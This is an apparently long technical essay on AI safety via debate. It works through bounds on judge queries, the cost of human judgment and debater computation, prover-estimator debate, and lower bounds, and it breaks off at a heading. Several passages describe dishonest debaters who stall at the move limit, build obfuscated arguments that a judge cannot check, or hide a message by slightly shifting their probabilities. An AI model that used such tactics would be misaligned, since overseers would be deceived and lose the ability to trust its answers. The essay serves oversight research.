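A plea of ignorance is justified only when the outcome depends on play beyond the move limit, not merely when longer lines of play exist. Irving and colleagues give two small examples in which Alice wants a high final score, Bob wants a low one, and the question is whether Bob can keep it to 4 or less. The debate is limited to two moves, though both games contain lines with three. In the first game, Bob can steer towards a score of 4 or 2 within the limit, so Alice can't defend a plea of ignorance. In the second, the score under perfect play is 5, but reaching it takes three moves. Alice heads for that line, and Bob can avoid it only by accepting a score of 10, so her plea succeeds.

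If Alice's plea succeeds, the overseer learns only that Bob couldn't force a win within this limit and under this protocol, and still doesn't know whether the answer to the original question is yes or no. A higher limit or a different protocol may help. For example, debaters who go through a trillion steps one at a time will exceed any practical limit, but they need only 40 rounds if they can repeatedly halve the computation. In the halving protocol, nobody has to argue about depth, because the number of steps determines the number of rounds before the debate starts.

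The judge also needs a rule for debates that reach the limit without a plea of ignorance. If the judge picks whoever seems to be ahead, a debater with a wrong answer can win by stalling at the right moment. Recording the question as unresolved would be safer. Irving and colleagues take a similar view of debates that people can't follow, writing that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

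The proposal still depends on how well Bob plays. If he could win in 60 moves but doesn't see how, Alice's plea of ignorance succeeds even though the question wasn't too deep. Judges might also accept such pleas too readily, and the debaters would then learn to plead ignorance about everything. Overseers would notice this, because they can count how often Alice pleads ignorance. Irving and colleagues warn that the opposite failure is harder to detect. If Alice answers confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't win by pointing this out, the result won't show that anything went wrong.

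## How many human judgments a debate needs

Human time is often the most expensive part of a debate, and two theorems limit how much of it a debate needs. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human judgments can stay constant as questions grow. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of bits a judge has to read grows only logarithmically. In conference slides on the 2023 result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that debate needs "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of queries because human judgment is expensive, but the bound on the slides is O(1), which doesn't specify the constant. The proofs contain enough detail to work out the numbers.

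### Counting the bits a judge reads

The 2026 paper introduces a measure called debate query complexity. Take a function that assigns "yes" or "no" to every question of n bits. Its debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge can get by with reading, in some debate that the debater with the right answer can always win. The bits can come from the question or from the debaters' statements, and the judge can choose where to look next after seeing the earlier bits. The debaters can write as much as they like. (One line of the paper says that the debaters don't know the question, but the proofs let both of them see it.)

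Suppose the question is whether a file of a million bits contains a 0. If it does, Alice writes down the position of a 0, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads 21 bits: those 20 and the bit at that position. If the file contains only 1s, Alice loses no matter which position she writes.

The judge must read at least 20 bits in any debate about this question. The judge always starts at the same place, then has two possible places to look next, depending on the first bit, then four, and so on. With 19 bits, there are at most 2¹⁹ − 1, or 524,287, places the judge could look, so some bits of the file never affect the verdict. If the only 0 is one of those bits, changing it to a 1 changes the right answer but leaves the game unchanged, so the same debater can still force a win. The same argument gives a lower bound of about log₂(n) for any function whose answer depends on every bit of the question.

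Randomness doesn't help much. For an n-bit question, a judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still has to read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits. For a million-bit question, that is at least 17 bits.

The upper bound comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer, everyone knows the circuit's layout, and Alice argues for "no".

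1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, rounded up.
3. The judge reads the name, the value Alice gave for that gate, and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If the right answer is "no", Alice can write the true values and Bob has no gate to name. If the right answer is "yes", the true value of the output gate is 1. If Alice writes 1 there, Bob names the output gate. If she writes 0, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate. So the judge never needs more than log₂(s) + 3 bits.

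For example, in the 9,999-gate circuit that checks whether a 10,000-bit string has an odd number of 1s, naming a gate takes 14 bits, so the judge reads 17 bits. The lower bound is 14, and neither bound has a hidden constant, so the number of bits the judge needs to read is between 14 and 17.

### Twenty bits for a million-bit question

In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the lower bound on the number of queries a judge needs to settle a million-bit question is about 20. The number of bits that the proof guarantees will be enough depends on the size of a circuit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs only about 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity."

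For families in PSPACE, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Alice then writes out every gate of the judge's check of that debate, and Bob names a gate as before. This way, Alice doesn't need to write out a circuit that answers the question itself, which might be impossibly large. Because the check runs in polynomial time, its circuit has at most about nᶜ gates for some fixed c, so the judge reads about c × log₂(n) + 3 bits. Big-O notation writes this as O(log n), which hides c.

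For a million-bit question, with the factor in front of nᶜ set to one, the numbers are:

| Gates in the judge's check | Bits the judge reads | Gate values Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| n | 23 | 10⁶ |
| n² | 43 | 10¹² |
| n³ | 63 | 10¹⁸ |
| n⁵ | 103 | 10³⁰ |

The judge's share remains small throughout, but Alice's doesn't. At n³, her gate values fill 125 petabytes.

The figure of 63 may be far too high. Nobody has found a specific function in NP that provably needs even 26 bits at this size, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why finding one would be hard. Proving that a function in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound they cite is about 5n.

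The words "regardless of the computational complexity" are still too strong. A counting argument like Shannon's shows that nearly all functions on a million bits have a debate query complexity above 999,900, because judges who read fewer bits have far too few possible rules to cover them. For those functions, the judge must read almost the whole question even with a debate. Most of them have no short description, so an overseer is unlikely to ask about one, but they show that the number of bits a judge must read depends on the function.

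Like circuit complexity, debate query complexity measures all questions of one size together. For a single question it is zero, because the judge's rule can contain the right answer, so the judge doesn't have to read anything. For two questions with different answers it is one, because the judge only needs to read one bit where the questions differ.

### A bit is not a judgment

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the measure as the amount of human oversight required, but a query reads one bit, and 63 bits are about eight characters of text. In the protocol, 60 of those bits name a gate, which a computer can look up. The other three are the values that the judge compares, and a computer can also check that 1 AND 0 is 0, so no part of the judge's job requires human judgment.

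This is possible because the model treats the judge's check as a circuit that everyone can inspect. If someone could write a person's considered opinion of a contract clause as a circuit of 10²⁰ gates, the bound would be only 70 bits. But nobody has such a circuit, so Alice can't write out its gates and Bob can't find a faulty one. The paper lists the effect of adding human value judgments as an open problem.

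If the disputed step is a question for a person, that person has to read the whole question to make one judgment. A question of 2,000 characters is 16,000 bits long at eight bits a character. The 2023 paper counts human judgments directly.

### When everyone gives the same answer

In the simplest version of the 2023 model, each small question has one fixed answer that any person would give. Under cross-examination, the judge then checks only the step that Bob names, which takes "at most one query" to human judgment (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). The constant in the theorem's O(1) bound is therefore one in this version.

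Even if a literature review requires human judgments on 500 studies, a single judgment settles the debate. If Bob disputes a routine step, such as a sum, no human judgment is needed.

People often disagree, however. Suppose Alice says that three quarters of qualified readers would find a clear flaw in a study. Even if she is exactly right, a reader picked at random will say "no flaw" a quarter of the time. One answer can't show whether her figure is right, so the judge has to ask many people.

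### The protocol for people who disagree

The protocol for varying answers goes through the program one step at a time.

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. If the step is a question for people, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person says yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1.
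3. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the probability that Alice has just stated.
4. If he does, the judge puts that question to many people. Bob wins if the share who say yes is too far from Alice's figure, and otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never objects, the last bit of the computation decides the debate.

A debater who picks numbers at random ensures that the result in step 2 is random, even if the opponent cheats, as long as neither sees the other's number beforehand. Alice can therefore cheat only by misstating probabilities. She could misstate each one slightly, and over a million steps these errors might add up to a wrong answer.

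The theorem limits how sensitive the program's output may be to the probabilities of people's answers. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing those probabilities by at most ε changes the probability that the program outputs "yes" by at most K × ε. Every program of T steps satisfies this with K of about T, but many programs have a much smaller K.

Suppose a program picks one clause of a contract at random, asks someone whether it is acceptable, and outputs the answer. If people become one percentage point more likely to say yes to every clause, the program also becomes one point more likely to output yes, so K is 1. Now suppose the program asks a separate question about each of 100 clauses and accepts the contract only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.9 percent, the program accepts about 90.5 percent of the time. Raising each probability by 0.1 points, to 100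 percent, raises the acceptance rate by about 9.5 points, so K is about 95.

### Twenty million answers

The 2023 paper sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192 × d² × log(100) answers, where the logarithm is the natural one (about 4.6). For K = 1, d is 150, and the judge needs

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers

to settle one disputed step. If each answer takes a minute and a working year has 2,000 hours, this is about 166 years of work. The number doesn't depend on the length of the program, so the theorem correctly calls it constant.

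It does depend on K, and grows with K². With K = 10, one dispute takes about 2 billion answers.

The paper's figure of 19.9 million answers is higher than necessary because its proof uses a fairly loose inequality for sampling error. The proof requires the judge's estimate to be within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98 percent of the time. Here that margin is 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, state a sharper inequality that reduces the number to 3.3 million. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 1.9 million when opinion is evenly divided. So the loose inequality accounts for a factor of about ten, and the rest is needed to estimate a proportion this precisely.

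The precision itself is also partly a choice. In the proof, the chance that a wrong "yes" wins is at most

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The first term is the program's own error rate, the second allows for small errors in Alice's probabilities, and the other two mostly allow for unlucky samples. They add up to exactly 2/5, which suggests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose 150 to get a tidy total rather than to save human time. The judge can be less precise if Alice's errors are allowed a larger share of the total. The table keeps the rest of the proof unchanged, with K = 1. The last column uses the sharper inequality and one minute per answer.

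| Program and guarantee | Precision needed | Answers, paper's formula | Answers, sharper inequality | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program right 2/3 of the time, right debater wins at least 60% (d = 150) | 0.08 points | 19.9 million | 3.3 million | 28 working years |
| Program right 2/3 of the time, right debater wins at least 55% (d = 20) | 0.6 points | 354,000 | 59,000 | 6 months |
| Program right 99% of the time, right debater wins at least 68% (d = 4) | 3.1 points | 14,000 | 2,400 | 1 week |

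The last row looks much more practical, but it requires a program that is almost always right to begin with. An overseer would also want to win far more than 68 percent of the time, which means repeating the debate and possibly judging several disputes.

### Asking people directly

The theorem assumes that the program gives the right answer with probability above 2/3 when real people answer its questions, once each. An overseer could therefore skip the debate and just run the program with people. This gives a better guarantee than the 3/5 that the theorem gives for the debate, and for small programs it is vastly cheaper:

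| Program | K | Answers to settle one dispute | Answers to run the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about one clause, picked at random | 1 | 20 million | 1 |
| Take the majority of 101 answers, each 55% likely to be yes | about 7 | about 1 billion | 101 |
| Require 100 yes answers, each 99.9% likely | about 95 | about 180 billion | 100 |

According to the paper, the protocol saves human judgments when K grows more slowly than the square root of the program's length. Once the constants are included, settling a dispute takes fewer judgments than running the whole program only if the program includes more than about 20 million × K² questions for people. The sharper inequality lowers this threshold to 3.3 million × K². A review of 500 studies is far below both thresholds. For a program with a billion questions and K = 1, settling a dispute would take about a fiftieth as many judgments as running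 the program.

This comparison is a little unfair to debate, because many debates would have no dispute. If both debaters follow the honest strategies in the proof, Bob objects in at most about 4 percent of debates. But even at 4 percent, the average would be about 800,000 answers per debate with the paper's constants.

### The machine-checked version

Irving also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The 2023 paper says that its constants differ from those in the Lean version and advises readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed, and the Lean code is the better source of sample sizes for anyone planning to run it.

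*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), the post announcing the code, describes the result as "a fairly simple theorem". In the posted protocol, the judge acts only once, when Bob rejects a probability, so humans still have to judge only one dispute. When someone asked about the probabilities of 3/5 in the theorem, Irving replied that they only need to be above 1/2. This suggests that the constants were never meant to estimate how much human judgment a debate needs.

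Even with other constants, the judge would still need to sample human answers. Suppose a program asks one question, and a third of people would answer yes. If Alice could overstate that share by more than 1/15 without losing, she would win more than 2/5 of the time. To keep the paper's guarantee, the judge has to detect an error of that size, which takes on the order of 1,000 answers if the judge is allowed to be wrong 2 percent of the time. So for K = 1, better constants could reduce 20 million to perhaps one or two thousand, but not to five or ten.

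The Lean version also improves the theorem for someone with a single question. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in a directory of Lean packages, explains that the paper's Lipschitz condition has to hold across all inputs, whereas the Lean version fixes the input. K then measures how sensitive the program is on the question under debate, which can make K much smaller. The program that requires 100 yes answers has a K of about 95 when each answer is almost certainly yes, but a K of only 2 when people are evenly split on every clause, because the program then almost never accepts and small changes in opinion hardly affect that.

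### A later protocol that asks for more

Holland and colleagues keep the values d = 150K and 192 × d² × log(100), so their paper doesn't reduce the number of human judgments an ordinary dispute needs. They consider a debater who gives the right answer but uses the debate to convey a hidden message. In their example, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. In the formal model, she raises or lowers all her probabilities very slightly, depending on the message, and each change is too small for Bob to dispute successfully.

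The protocol therefore lets Bob object that Alice's last W probabilities have all drifted in the same direction. To settle the objection, the judge collects 192 × d² × log(100W) answers for each of the W steps. With K = 1 and W = 100, that is 40 million answers per step and 4 billion in total if people have to answer the questions at all 100 steps. A sharper inequality in the same paper would reduce the total to about 330 million.

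In their analysis, the coarser tolerances in the table above save human time but also make it easier for Alice to convey her message. She can shift her probabilities by up to 1/(16d) with little risk of an objection, and the information she conveys grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps. With the hidden constant set to one, she needs about 5.8 million steps to convey her message when d is 150, but only about 4,100 when d is 4.

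### Predicted answers

At every step, the debaters need even more answers than the judge, but they predict these instead of asking people. The 2023 paper also proposes using people only during training. Afterwards, the debaters still hold the debate, but the overseer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Each dispute in training then needs 20 million answers from people. But if Bob objects to the answer on an important question after training, the overseer has to either collect that many answers or leave the question open.

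A model could also predict the judge's 20 million answers, which would further reduce the number of human judgments needed. Developers already train reward models on a limited sample of human ratings to predict others. The debate would then be about the model's predictions of what people would say, and the Lipschitz condition limits how much errors in those predictions can affect the result. If the model's probabilities are never off by more than 5 points, the program's chance of outputting the right answer falls by at most 5 points when K is 1, from 67 percent to 62. When K is 7, it could fall by 35 points, to 32 percent.

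This limit depends on the model's *worst* error on any question the program might ask, but tests usually measure the average error. If a model is badly wrong on one question in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random questions will miss the error about 90 percent of the time. A debater who has trained against that model has a strong incentive to steer the debate towards such a question. Real people also have blind spots, and the slides leave the problem of debaters who exploit them to future work.

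### Asking for a verdict

Much of the need for human judgments comes from defining the right result of each step as an exact probability. An overseer could instead define it as whatever most people would say. Each small question then has one fixed answer, so the overseer can use the simple protocol, in which Bob disputes a single step.

The judge still has to find out what most people think, but this takes few answers if opinion is lopsided. If 90 percent of people agree, the majority among nine randomly chosen people matches the general view 99.9 percent of the time. At one minute per answer, settling the dispute takes nine minutes. If opinion is split 51 to 49, the judge may need about 23,000 answers to find the majority with 99 percent confidence. A debater who is losing will look for a closely split question to dispute.

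A fixed panel would avoid this. If the instructions define the right answer as the majority verdict of nine named people, and each of them would always answer the same question the same way, settling any dispute takes exactly nine judgments, however evenly the public is divided. But the debaters then have to predict how those nine people would vote on close questions, and the debate only establishes what follows from the panel's opinions.

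## How much computation the debaters need

In the theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018, the debaters have unlimited computing power. Later protocols need only about as much computation as carrying out the full argument once, and less for some arguments. The debaters may still have to do a lot of work when the judge does little. Under the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026, a circuit with a trillion times as many gates adds only 40 bits to what the judge reads, but Alice has to write a trillion times as many gate values.

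### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave protocols in which the honest debater needs O(T log T) time for an argument of T steps, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The debater carries out the argument once, which takes T steps. The factor log T appears because the abstract computer in the proof needs about log T bits to record its current position, so simulating one step takes about log T time. With the hidden constant set to one, an argument of a million steps takes 20 million units of time, and one of a trillion steps takes 40 trillion. (If people's answers vary, the sampling multiplies this by K².)

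Halving the disputed stretch takes little extra computation. Alice may not have room to store the program's memory after every step, but she can rerun the disputed stretch in each round. Each stretch is half as long as the one before, so the reruns add at most T steps in total. Bob can check both halves of every disputed stretch in fewer than 2T steps.

Finding the answer takes T steps even without a debate, so these protocols are close to the best possible. But T counts steps small enough for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for an AI system that writes software, this would mean documentation so complete that it answers every plausible criticism of the code in advance.

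Suppose an AI system reasons in 1,000 large steps, and justifying each one to a person would take 1,000 small steps, so the full argument has a million small steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a tempting shortcut in which Alice writes only the large steps, Bob names a faulty one, and Alice expands that one alone. She writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With three levels of 1,000 steps, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

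### Obfuscated arguments

The shortcut works only if Bob can tell which large step is faulty. In the debate about a product of two large primes, both debaters know that one of Alice's intervals contains a factor, but neither knows which. Bob then has to search everything below the large steps, so the shortcut saves no computation.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that people playing the dishonest debater could often build such arguments in ordinary language. The debates were about physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. In the general recipe, the dishonest debater asserts a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. The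 debater has almost certainly asserted something false, without knowing which subclaim is false, and can use it to support the wrong answer.

An obfuscated argument is hard for a judge to tell from an honest one because almost all of its steps are correct. If one step in 10,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find nothing wrong 99 percent of the time. The honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. If an argument needs 60 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the whole argument has a 55 percent chance of being sound.

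They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it were its conclusion wrong. This holds if the argument is small, or if it takes many flaws to overturn its conclusion. They also pointed out that debaters with enough computation to check every step don't need a clever protocol, because they can write out the entire argument and run a checker over it. A protocol that avoids writing out the argument is useful only if it takes less computation than that.

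### Stable arguments

The later protocols are for arguments that take many flaws to overturn. Alice splits a claim into q subclaims, splits each of those again, and continues for d levels. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. The bottom level of the full tree has qᵈ claims, called leaves, each small enough for a person to judge.

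Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. An adversary has to overturn 50 of the 200 to remove the majority. If the adversary picks those 50 at random, each of the 200 studies is wrong with probability 1/4, but the claim is wrong with probability 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, and no other way of choosing the errors gives a higher ratio, so ρ is 4.

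If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. An adversary can make one randomly chosen subclaim false, so each is false with probability only 1/q, but the conclusion always fails. Splitting a computation in half is an argument of this kind, with ρ = q = 2, because both halves have to be correct.

A single indispensable subclaim has a smaller effect. If the argument about the drug also depends on Alice having restated the question correctly, an adversary can attack either the restatement or the majority, so ρ rises from 4 to 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, expects most computations in practice to have at least one such subclaim.

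### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In it, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. A random draw comes up "yes" with Bob's probability. Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
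4. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. There are 2^q combinations.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the combining rule turns these values into 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If Alice said "too low", her reward is proportional to this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
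6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 6 with it and Bob's probability for it.
7. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's last reward compares that judgment with Bob's probability in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ at each level, from 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start to 1 at the end.

Suppose there is one level, ρ is 2, and two of three studies support a drug. Alice correctly says that most of them do. If Bob agrees with her throughout, she gets only the initial reward of 1/4. If Bob says that the answer is certainly "no", she loses the initial reward, but he has to describe the studies. If he describes them truthfully, he contradicts himself, and she gets 1/2. To stay consistent, he can say that only one of the two supporting studies is sound and that each is equally likely to be the sound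 one. Alice then picks one of them, and a person confirms it. Bob gave it a probability of only 1/2, so she again gets 1/2, and he loses twice as much as he would have by agreeing with her.

Now suppose Alice is wrong, and her argument rests on ten subclaims of which one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can defeat this obfuscated argument without locating its flaw. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. This fits his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. If she picks a subclaim and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero.

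Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument that isn't stable, and the protocol then treats that correct argument like an obfuscated one. Suppose Alice is right, her claim needs 100 subclaims that are all true, and the debate has one level with ρ set to 4. Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that he doesn't know which. His probabilities are off by only one percentage point each, so Alice gets 0.01 at the end, less than the 1/16 she would have got if Bob had agreed with her.

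In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for other researchers, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. In the comments on the summary, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 update, where the problem was to tell correct but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. She noted that stability excludes any argument in which every step has to be right, including mathematical proofs. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

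Irving also explained that Bob needs access to the same knowledge and rules of thumb as Alice, so this protocol still depends on debaters of similar strength.

The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The revised paper of July 2026 uses the definition given above, which limits the probability that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong.

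### What Bob's probabilities cost

The theorem says that some Bob of limited size does well enough against any given Alice. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debate costs on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²

calls to functions that Alice could also compute. Here n is the length of the question in bits, and η is the extra reward that a dishonest Alice may still be able to collect. An honest Alice is only sure of an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so η has to be much smaller than that. For a guarantee that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, the theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1).

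Take q = 3, ρ = 2, d = 10, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, which guarantees that Alice is right more than 75 percent of the time. A ρ of 2 is enough for any majority of three subclaims. With the hidden constant set to one, the factors are:

- q × 2^(3q) = 1,536
- n × d³ = 1,000,000
- 1/η² = (2,048/0.05)², or about 1.7 × 10⁹

Their product is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ calls. At a million calls a second, one debate would take about 82,000 years. The whole tree has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves, so the debate would take about 44 trillion times as many calls as checking every leaf.

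This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained Bob might need far less computation. But setting the hidden constant to one probably makes the bound too low. The proof builds Bob by starting with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations and correcting them whenever some test that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the truth by more than δ. This takes up to 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, with δ = η/(2d + 1). In the example, that is about 5 × 10¹³ corrections per level, and Bob must repeat all of them each time he answers. Including the 9 and the exact value of δ multiplies the estimate by about 40, to 10²⁰ calls.

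The bound also leaves out the computation needed to find such a Bob through training. Developers would have to find him that way because nobody can run the construction in the proof.

### When the bound beats checking everything

Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by q. It also multiplies the bound on the debate's computation by at least ρ², because η shrinks by a factor of ρ and appears squared in the bound's denominator. If q is no larger than ρ², the bound never falls below the computation needed to check every leaf, at any depth. In the example, q = 3 and ρ² = 4, so adding levels makes the comparison worse for debate.

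Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the saving occurs when ρ is much smaller than q. The more precise condition is q > ρ², but raising q to meet it also increases the factor 2^(3q). With ρ = 4, q must be at least 17, which makes 2^(3q) at least 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

A deep enough tree makes up for any fixed factor. With ρ = 4, q = 17, n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and the hidden constant still set to one, the two methods need the same amount of computation at about 1,240 levels. Widening the tree reduces this depth up to a point, but never below 120 levels, and a tree that deep always has more than 10²⁰⁰ leaves. With ρ = 2, the smallest tree for which the two methods need equal computation is 12 or 13 subclaims wide and just under 50 levels deep. It has about 10⁵² leaves, too many for any overseer to choose either method.

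The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer prover-estimator debate to exhaustive checking on any question someone could debate in practice. The protocol may still help with training. If Bob picks subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he may need about qᵈ debates to find a single flaw, while prover-estimator debate should give a useful signal after about ρᵈ debates. In the example, qᵈ is 59,049 and ρᵈ is 1,024.

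The UK AI Security Institute invites researchers to "shave one of these factors off or show that the bound is tight." The table shows how much two possible improvements, both unproven, would help when ρ is 4 and q is 99, with the other numbers as before.

| Bound on the cost of a debate | Depth where the costs meet | Leaves at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| As proved | 132 | 10²⁶⁴ |
| With 1/η in place of 1/η² | 73 | 10¹⁴⁶ |
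| Without the factor 2^(3q) | 16 | 10³¹ |
| With both changes | 7 | 10¹³ |

For wide arguments, removing the factor of 2^(3q) would help most. The Institute's agenda, written for the 2025 version, traces a factor of 2^q to the old definition of stability. That factor remains under the new definition because Bob still writes down a probability for every combination of subclaims. The Institute suspects that no fast procedure for constructing Bob exists in general, and asks for a proof, a counterexample, or natural assumptions under which one exists.

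### Choosing subclaims by weight

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol covers the same class of arguments but doesn't use Bob's probabilities. At each level, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If her answers don't combine to give her answer to the main claim, she loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it until a person judges a single leaf.

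The protocol specifies how likely Bob is to pick each subclaim. He gives every subclaim a nonnegative weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses weights with the smallest possible total, which is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the combining rule at Alice's answers. At the true answers, this quantity equals the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable. If the total at Alice's answers exceeds the limit ρ fixed in advance, her argument is too fragile and she loses. Otherwise, Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

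Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, which is within a limit of 4. Because the weights are equal, he is equally likely to pick any of the 66, so his chance of picking one that Alice is wrong about is at least 17/66, or about 26 percent.

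The same reasoning works for any combining rule. If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, her wrong answers to subclaims must form a set with a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he reaches a wrong leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and about 4.6 × ρᵈ runs are enough to catch a false claim 99 percent of the time. (The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100.)

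With majorities over 99 papers at each of three levels and ρ = 4, this takes about 295 runs and 295 human judgments, while the full tree has 970,299 leaves. In each run, an honest Alice answers 99 subclaims at each level, so 295 runs take 87,615 answers. This saves her a factor of 11 over the full tree, much less than the factor of about 3,300 saved in human judgments. She also has to know the answer to every subclaim, because the protocol doesn't help her find it.

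Bob's part is easy for a majority vote, because all the papers on Alice's side get the same weight. For an arbitrary combining rule, he may have to consider up to 2^q sets of errors, or about 6 × 10²⁹ when q is 99. So either the combining rule should be simple or the splits should be narrow.

The number of runs depends heavily on how one-sided the evidence is. The table gives the number needed for 99 percent confidence when every claim is a majority over 99 subclaims.

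| Subclaims that must agree | ρ | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 99 | 2 | 37 | 147 | 4,700 |
| At least 74 of 99 | 3 | 124 | 1,119 | 272,000 |
| At least 66 of 99 | 4 | 295 | 4,716 | 4.8 million |
| Leaves in the full tree | | 970,299 | 9.5 × 10⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

At one minute per judgment, 295 judgments take about five hours, but 4.8 million take 40 working years. If one subclaim at every level were indispensable, ρ would rise from 4 to 5, and the number of runs would nearly double, from 295 to 576. If all 99 subclaims had to be true at every level, ρ would be 99, and the debate would take 4.6 times as many runs as there are leaves.

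### A lower bound for one argument

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Anyone who checks a particular argument tree and may be wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

judgments. This bound has no hidden constant. It applies to one tree of a fixed size, which makes it unusually informative for somebody with a single question. If ρ is exactly 4 at every split, d is 3 and ε is 0.01, the checker needs at least 63 judgments. The protocol uses 295, so a better protocol could save at most a factor of about 4.7.

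To see why, suppose a checker asks for m judgments. However it distributes them over the leaves, there is a set of leaves whose reversal would change the answer to the main question, and the probability that the checker looks at any of them is at most m/ρᵈ. If it looks at none of them, it gets the same judgments whether or not the set is reversed, so it gives the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

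A checker with the right answer written into its program doesn't contradict the theorem. Although the tree is fixed, the checker has to be reliable both for the judgments people would really give and for the altered ones, and a stored answer is wrong in one of those two cases.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The checker can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments.
- Every leaf asks a different question. If all the leaves asked the same one, a single answer would settle them all.
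- At every split, the combining rule has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers.
- The tree is given. If Alice can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, the bound for that argument is lower.

The theorem treats Bob and the judge as one checker, so its count includes the judgments that Bob predicts. It is therefore consistent with the 2023 cross-examination protocol, in which the judge asks for at most one human judgment. Bob may have to predict the judgment at all 970,299 leaves before he can name a wrong one.

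Under the same assumptions, Bob could combine the two methods. He could play out about 295 runs against copies of Alice, predict the human judgment at the end of each, and ask a person to judge only if a prediction contradicts Alice's answer. A single human judgment would then settle the dispute. Bob would still need to make dozens of predictions, and the result would depend on their accuracy.

### Getting past the lower bound

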